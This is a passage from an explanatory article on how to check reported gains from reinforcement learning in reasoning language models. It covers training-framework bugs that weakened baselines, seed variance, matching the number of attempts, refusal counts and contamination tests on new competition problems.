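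Some papers already include a control of this kind. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a model for being confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. To check whether the model was only learning the answer format, they trained a second copy with a reward for format alone. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.2 before training, 77.4 with the format reward and 82.3 with the confidence reward. The mathematics version of the model scored 83.4, 87.3 and 88.2, so the format reward alone achieved most of that model's gain.

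Both starting scores are within a point of those Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, so this paper passes the first check. But one sentence in the text describes the mathematics models as starting at or near zero. When the text and the table disagree like this, readers should rely on the table and ask which evaluation the sentence describes.

### A baseline with bugs in it

A baseline can also fail because its training code is faulty. Language models that solve mathematics problems usually go through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In 2025 several groups proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two stages into one, and reported that these beat the standard sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the advantage to two bugs in the software that trained the baselines.

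The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, DeepSpeed splits each batch of examples into pieces, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) and then updates the weights once. An option that moves the update to the computer's main processor copied only the gradients from the first piece, so the other examples in the batch had no effect. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and produced no error message.

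The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a framework built on DeepSpeed, and in some other frameworks. The software should average the error over all the words in a batch, but it averaged within each piece and then averaged the averages. If one piece has 100 words with an average error of 2, and another has 900 words with an average error of 1, the right figure is 1.1. The faulty code gives 1.5 because the short piece counts as much as the long one.

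Limozin and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with each bug fixed separately to measure its effect. They used three seeds per version and averaged the scores over six tests.

| Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF as released | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separately written framework | 53.8 |

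The last row is the best evidence that the fixes are correct, because an independent program gave nearly the same result. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug weakened only the methods they were compared with.

With a sound supervised stage, the standard sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method, and 52.2 for supervised fine-tuning alone. SRFT's own baseline had a different problem, a learning rate that was a tenth of what the other groups used. Better settings raised that baseline from 48.3 to 53.8 on a slightly different set of tests, which cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

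The standard sequence got an extra stage of training, which could make the comparison unfair, so Limozin and colleagues cut its reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50. It still averaged 55.6 and used less total computation than either of the two mixed-policy methods for which they calculated that total.

Limozin and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B is less convincing than it looks. The standard sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method 21.5, but the second figure came from a paper that used a simpler prompt for Llama. They suspect that Llama's trouble with the full prompt resulted from faulty fine-tuning. They may be right, but the 22-point gap still reflects differences in both method and prompt. SRFT also kept its lead on tests of science and general knowledge, by 62.5 to 59.9.

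DeepSpeed has accepted their fix, verl had corrected the averaging bug in November 2025, and they sent a fix for OpenRLHF. Older papers that used these frameworks still contain the old numbers, so a reviewer who sees a supervised baseline from late 2024 or 2025 should ask which framework and version produced it.

### Matching the number of attempts

A trained model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem and how those attempts are combined. One paper may report the average of 64 attempts, another the average of 5, and another pass@k. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-scored seven published models under one protocol, averaging 32 single attempts and using the same answer checker.

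The largest drop was for Open-RS3, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which fell from a published 46.7 to 30.9 on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. But across 14 comparisons, the published score was higher than the new one eight times and lower six times. The largest underestimate was for a model whose developers had reported 79.3 on another competition set, where it scored 85.7 when retested.

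These figures cover only the trained models, so we can't tell from them how much of each gain remains. Tu and colleagues treat them as evidence that scores are sensitive to the evaluation method. They recommend giving the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy as that number grows. If the untrained model catches up after a few more attempts, training mainly made the model more consistent.

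They also recommend reporting how often each model declines to answer. On one set of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 12.5% for the original model and 10.0% for the trained one. The trained model's overall score could rise just because it guesses more.

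### Twenty scores for the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. A single model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 13 on another small competition set. Averaging ten evaluations made the results much steadier, but moving the same model between five computing clusters still shifted its AIME score by as much as 8 points.

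They next re-tested published models with ten evaluations each on the small sets. On AIME 2024, the small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7. Open-RS3, which was trained from it, averaged 29.7, close to the 30.9 that Tu and colleagues found. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models is about −3 to 5 points, so the re-test did not reproduce the large published gain. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0, and the interval for its gain is about 3 to 14 points. Its lead was almost as large on AIME 2025, where it averaged 30.3 and the DeepSeek model averaged 22.3.

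For some other models, whether the gain counts as significant depends on the statistical test. Hochlehnert and colleagues find that such gains fall within the original model's range of scores, but they base that range on the spread of single evaluations. This test is too strict for an average of ten evaluations, whose standard error is only about a third of that spread. For example, they class a model called STILL-3 as showing no significant gain, although its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 has an interval of about 1 to 11 points. The interval includes zero only after a Bonferroni correction for the nine models trained from the same starting point. The correction is reasonable here, but the conclusion depends on it.

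All of these evaluations used one trained copy of each model, so they show only whether that copy is better than its starting point. Finding out whether the same training method would produce a good copy again requires new training runs.

### New problems and other models

The last check is whether the gain also appears on a different benchmark. For language models, a competition held after the model's release is a convenient test, because the model can't have seen the problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, which they call overfitting. Oat-Zero, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, scored 28.0% on AIME 2024 compared with the base model's 20.7%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 8.8% compared with 8.7%. However, the 2025 problems are harder for these models, and 8.7% is fewer than three problems out of 30,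 so a small real gain would be hard to see.

Open Reasoner Zero did much better. It beat the version of its model that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions on five of six tests, including both years of AIME. (The paper's text credits it with all six, but its table shows it behind on the science problems of Minerva, 31.6 to 34.9.)

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same completion test as *Mirage or Method?* to look for leaked test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, but none from a set published in May 2025, after the model's release. They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards improved it steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable gain and inverted rewards made it worse.

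They conclude that leaked problems are the main reason random rewards seem to help Qwen. The experiments in *Mirage or Method?* suggest otherwise, since random rewards nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on puzzles it could not complete from memory. The two studies used different Qwen models and puzzles, and the Python habit that Shao and colleagues found could help on some problems but not others. By both accounts, a gain from random rewards on MATH-500 is weak evidence of a gain on other problems.

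Testing a gain on a different model is as informative as testing it on different problems. In the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards hurt Llama and OLMo2-7B, an open model from another laboratory, while correct rewards helped both.

### What a failed check proves

If a gain disappears after someone fixes the baseline, the published comparison no longer supports the claim, but the method may still work. Limozin and colleagues point out that mixed-policy training might help a model that has already had sound supervised fine-tuning, which none of the papers they examined had tried. Chandak and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much the seven papers' methods improve the model, not that the methods fail.

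Re-evaluators are prone to designer bias in reverse, because they know the baseline well, have a reason to tune it, and can get attention by overturning a popular result. The same five checks therefore apply to their work. Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY, one of the mixed-policy methods, with a single seed, and their copy averaged 46.3 on the mathematics tests, compared with the 50.1 its developers had reported. By the first check, that copy is a weak stand-in for the original. Their main conclusion still holds because the standard sequence also beats the published 50.1. Re-evaluators who compare a strong baseline only with a weak copy of the new method repeat the mistake they are trying to correct.

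A reviewer who finds a problem can usually ask for one specific experiment instead of rejecting the method. If the starting score is suspicious, the reviewer can ask for the trained and untrained models to be evaluated with the same prompt and the same number of attempts. If the baseline was untuned, the reviewer can ask for it to be tuned with the same search budget as the new method. Some problems are hard to find without the original code and settings. Patterson and colleagues needed the original code to find the 10,000 random actions. Limozin and colleagues could not fully verify the supervised stage behind two of the five methods, because one group had not released its configuration and the other had not described its settings. Without that information, researchers who fail to reproduce a result can't tell whether the method doesn't work or they missed an undocumented step.
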